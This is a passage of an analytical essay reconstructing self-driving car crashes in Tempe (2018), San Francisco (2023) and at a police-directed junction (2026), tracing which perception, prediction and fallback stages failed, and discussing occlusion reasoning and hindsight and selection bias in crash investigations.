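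The software never classified her as a pedestrian. This mattered because the prediction stage relied heavily on the class, even though a car should also avoid bicycles and unknown objects. Each time the class changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored the positions it had already recorded. Without that history, it predicted her path from a "goal" that it assigned to each class. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along it. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Even if it had classified her correctly, the software might not have predicted that she would cross, because it did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone as a pedestrian without interruption.

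The ignored positions contained the missing information. She covered roughly 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, an average of about 1.6 m/s. Extending that movement in a straight line, as the constant-velocity predictor in Shah and colleagues' tests does, would have placed her in the car's lane as the car arrived.

### The suppressed second

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression, and the operator received no alert when it began. If the car could avoid the collision within both limits after that second, the system braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and braked less, slowing the car gently.

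Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Its records for the previous 18 months list 37 other crashes and incidents involving test cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The company therefore had reason to worry about sudden braking, although NTSB does not report how many of these collisions followed it.

Without the one-second suppression of braking, the impact speed would have been only slightly lower. Braking that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. If it had started braking at once within its limits, it would have reached her at about 35 mph (56 km/h) instead of 39 mph (63 km/h). With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph (37 km/h). Both estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

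The more serious error came earlier. Within its original limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it came within that distance of the collision point about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane. By the time it detected the emergency, it could no longer stop the car within those limits.

A separate system might have kept the error from causing the crash. Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and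 in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo's system, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard car of this model also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when this would only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself on a case its engineers already knew, so the result shows that they had corrected this sequence of errors but not how the software would handle an unfamiliar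 one.

### The operator and the company

The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The pedestrian came into a driver's normal field of attention about 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car left a bend. A driver who then took 2.1 seconds to react, the average in Gold and colleagues' simulator study, would have started braking about 34 metres away. Braking at the 9 m/s² that police measured on that road, the car could have stopped in about 21 metres.

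The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had done too little to assess risks, supervise its operators and counter "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, removing a second person who might have seen the pedestrian or noticed the phone. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber almost certainly knew about the problem, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

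Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking, suppressed its own and removed the second operator. It had a practical reason for each decision, but all three depended on the remaining operator being alert. A review of each decision on its own could have accepted all three, and Uber had no safety division to examine them together.

The report also lists two contributing factors outside Uber's control: the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. But Uber's operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. The software had no goal for this behaviour.

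### San Francisco, 2023: a run-over classified as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned from outside investigators.

| Time from impact | On the road | In the software | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead, against her signal | Soon predicts that she will cross the car's lane in time | Accelerates from 9 km/h |
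| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Does not consider a collision between her and the Nissan | Keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her | Loses track of her about a second later | Holds 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the car's lane 6.6 m ahead | Tracks her only intermittently | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 s | She is directly ahead | Detects occupied space and an imminent collision | Commands braking and steering |
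| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, then runs over her | Classifies the collision as a side impact | Brakes hard |
| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath | Does not recognise that she is there | Starts to pull over 0.05 s later |
| 5.8 s | Her body makes a wheel slip | Detects impaired movement | Slows to a stop by 8.8 s |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h, and she suffered severe injuries.

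The first missed opportunity was in prediction. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the impact, but the software checked only for conflicts with its own car, not for those between two other road users. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. It could have stopped in about 14 metres with a half-second delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s².

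The car had much less time at the next opportunity. According to the technical report, it could still have avoided her entirely if it had started to respond when she entered its lane. Stopping from 30 km/h at 7 m/s² takes nearly 5 of the available 6.6 metres, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for the sensors, software and brakes to respond. The car took about half a second to issue its commands. A human driver could not have reacted in 0.2 seconds either, though one who had just seen a car hit someone in the next lane might already have been braking.

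Cruise staff said that tracking a pedestrian through such an event was unrealistic, and the law firm that wrote the main report stressed that nothing would have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that this is narrowly true, but argues that robotaxis will regularly encounter other people's mistakes, and that this car recorded the pedestrian stopping in traffic and captured the Nissan's impact on camera. He adds that the robotaxi accelerated while she was still crossing its lane, which may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down.

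After the impact, the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar. The collision software relied on the last available tracking data and classified the event as a side impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move, although the car was already in the kerb lane and pulling over would have achieved little.

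Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. The monitor that detected the slipping wheel eventually stopped the car, but seconds too late. Without it, the car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet (30 metres). The monitor compared the wheel's rotation with the car's movement, so it could work without recognising a person. It was the only check that depended on neither the object classes nor the map.

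The outside investigators found no hardware or software fault, so this case falls under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without such a fault.

### A minimal risk condition with someone under the car

The pullover was a fallback intended to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman objects to relying on this concept because, despite the name, the stopped state need not be the one with the least risk. In San Francisco the car had already stopped, and the dragging all happened as it tried to stop somewhere better. Koopman argues that the software's recent data indicated a likely collision with a pedestrian, so the car should not have moved again without at least a remote operator's approval.

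A simple calculation supports him. Assume moving with a person underneath is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane until someone has checked. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the probability that someone is under the car is below 0.1%. Such a low estimate was unjustifiable when the software had lost track of a pedestrian beside the car two seconds before a collision. Because the software classified the event as a side impact, its decision did not account for the possibility that someone was under the car.

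Staying put can also be the wrong choice. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car that a routing error sent onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, before the company had cleared that car for motorways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but just over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. The Waymo was in a stable, stopped state, but its location created the danger.

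In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay in place after a crash like this one. The change addresses the pullover, but it still depends on the software recognising the type of crash. A safer default would be to stay in place whenever the type of crash is uncertain, and to move only with positive evidence that nobody is underneath or that staying is more dangerous.

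### May 2026: an officer hidden by traffic

TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* retells the account in Waymo's recall filing of a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction appeared clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle.

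Perception and planning both worked at first, since the car recognised the officer's signal and obeyed it. It then moved off while the officer and the other vehicle, both of which it needed to know about, were out of view. The signal was useful because an officer can see traffic that a waiting driver cannot. Once the signal no longer kept the car stopped, the decision to move depended on sensors that could not detect what was behind the obstacle.

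TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture. That is the simplest explanation, but the events described also fit software that stored the signal for only a few seconds, or that treated an apparently clear junction as permission to go. Waymo's earlier school-bus recall is a reason to be cautious about the memory explanation. In that case, cars also moved off before the signal to stop had ended, but according to the filing published by NHTSA, Waymo had built in features to avoid holding up buses. That points to a conflict between two planning rules, which more memory would not resolve.

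An ordinary tracking rule could have produced the lost memory, if that was the cause. In the stop-sign experiments described earlier, a tracker with Apollo's settings removed an object after missing it in six images in a row. A 16-metre lorry passing at 8 m/s hides an officer for about two seconds, or 20 images at ten images a second. A rule meant to remove false objects would then delete the officer, and the instruction to stop might be lost too. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its software works this way.

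Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, according to TecnoAndroid, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. That was almost six months after the crash. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, and Rivers believes it covers the company's whole fleet. TecnoAndroid attributes the late disclosure partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

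The right rule seems more obvious after the crash than it is. A car that waits until the officer waves it on may block the junction if the officer has left or has waved on the whole line of cars at once. The car could ask remote staff for help, but requests from many cars can overwhelm them, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

### Which later stage could have caught each error

| Crash | Early error | What could have caught it | Why it did not |
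|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Each new class erased the pedestrian's movement | Prediction from recorded positions | The software ignored them |
| | | Volvo's emergency braking | Uber had switched it off |
| | | The operator | She was looking at her phone |
| San Francisco | The software classified a run-over as a side impact | The side camera | The software did not track the legs it showed |
| | | Remote staff | The car moved before they connected |
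| | | The wheel-slip monitor | It reacted only after the dragging had begun |
| Junction, 2026 | The stop signal lapsed when the officer was hidden | A rule against entering without a clear view | Not public |

In Tempe and at the junction in 2026, the system had useful evidence and apparently stopped using it. In San Francisco, the software settled on the wrong category, a minor side impact, and chose to pull over. That is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, so a test of the pullover alone would have found nothing wrong.

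In San Francisco and at the junction, the software also had to estimate whether someone it could no longer detect was still there. Probability theory gives a rule for this:

odds after = odds before × P(no detection | still there) / P(no detection | gone)

Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, to an officer still being at the junction. If the view is clear and the detector finds a visible officer in 90% of images, one miss multiplies the odds by 0.1, and the probability falls to about 66%. A second independent miss lowers it to about 16%. But if a lorry blocks the view, the software will detect nothing whether the officer is there or not, so a miss leaves the odds unchanged. The probability should then stay at 95% while the lorry is in the way, apart from a small allowance for the officer walking off.

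Likewise, in San Francisco the lidar could not detect objects in most of the space the pedestrian was in, so the missing detections were very weak evidence that she had gone. In Tempe the radar and lidar kept detecting an object, and only its classification changed. A new classification is a reason to reconsider where an object may go next, but it does not change the object's earlier positions.

Keeping old evidence can also cause errors. A tracker that never deletes anything would keep reporting objects that have left the road, and when an object's class changes, the tracker may have switched to a different object. To apply the rule, the software has to know which parts of the scene its sensors can currently observe. A list of detected objects does not contain that information, so the perception system has to pass it on separately.

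Later stages could also have reduced the harm without correcting the early error. The Tempe car could have slowed for an object of uncertain class near its lane, and the Waymo car could have crept forward until it could see past the obstacle. Both responses take extra time but improve safety even if nobody knows which stage is wrong.

### Hindsight and selection

A single reconstruction can prove that a particular chain of errors is possible. Uber's test programme assumed that an operator would intervene when the software failed, and the Tempe crash showed that the operator might not. Estimating how often such a chain occurs requires different evidence.

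Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. After the crash, a police officer drove the Uber car towards the site at 5 mph and reported seeing a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer knew that someone would be there and where to look, so this distance overstates how far away an unsuspecting driver would have seen a pedestrian. NTSB's conclusion about an attentive driver also drew on an analysis of sight lines and its investigators' observations of the street lighting.

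The same problem affects proposed remedies. Robotaxis pass people waiting in the middle of the road every day, nearly always without harm. In San Francisco, the pedestrian's stop in the next lane seems an obvious reason to brake because the outcome is known. To judge a rule to brake in every such case, engineers would have to run it on thousands of uneventful drives and count the needless stops. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). The result therefore does not show what would have happened at the 45 mph allowed in Tempe.

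Studying only crashes also makes safeguards look less reliable than they are. If three safeguards each fail independently in one of 100 dangerous encounters, and a crash happens only when all three fail, there will be one crash per million such encounters on average. Someone investigating these crashes will find that every safeguard failed every time, although each one works in 99% of dangerous encounters. The long list of failures in Tempe is partly a result of this selection, because an encounter with fewer failures would probably not have led to a crash or an investigation.

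Even when the amount of driving is known, a single death gives only a rough estimate of risk. Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Treating the death as one random event in 50,000 trips gives a 95% confidence interval from about one death in 2 million trips to one in 9,000. But this route was chosen for the calculation only because someone died there, so the result overstates the risk of a typical test route.

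Reviewing every serious crash in a period avoids choosing cases for their drama. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo car was involved and someone was injured or an airbag deployed. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles over those months. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, another road user ran into a moving one. These three groups make up 92% of the crashes, and most are unlike the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. Where a Waymo's own actions may have contributed, it was usually too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place.

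The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, which may omit an early misjudgement that a full log would show. For example, a description of a rear-end collision might not mention that the Waymo car had braked for an object that wasn't there. The review also excludes errors that injured nobody and triggered no airbag, such as moving off against an officer's signal and crossing an empty junction.
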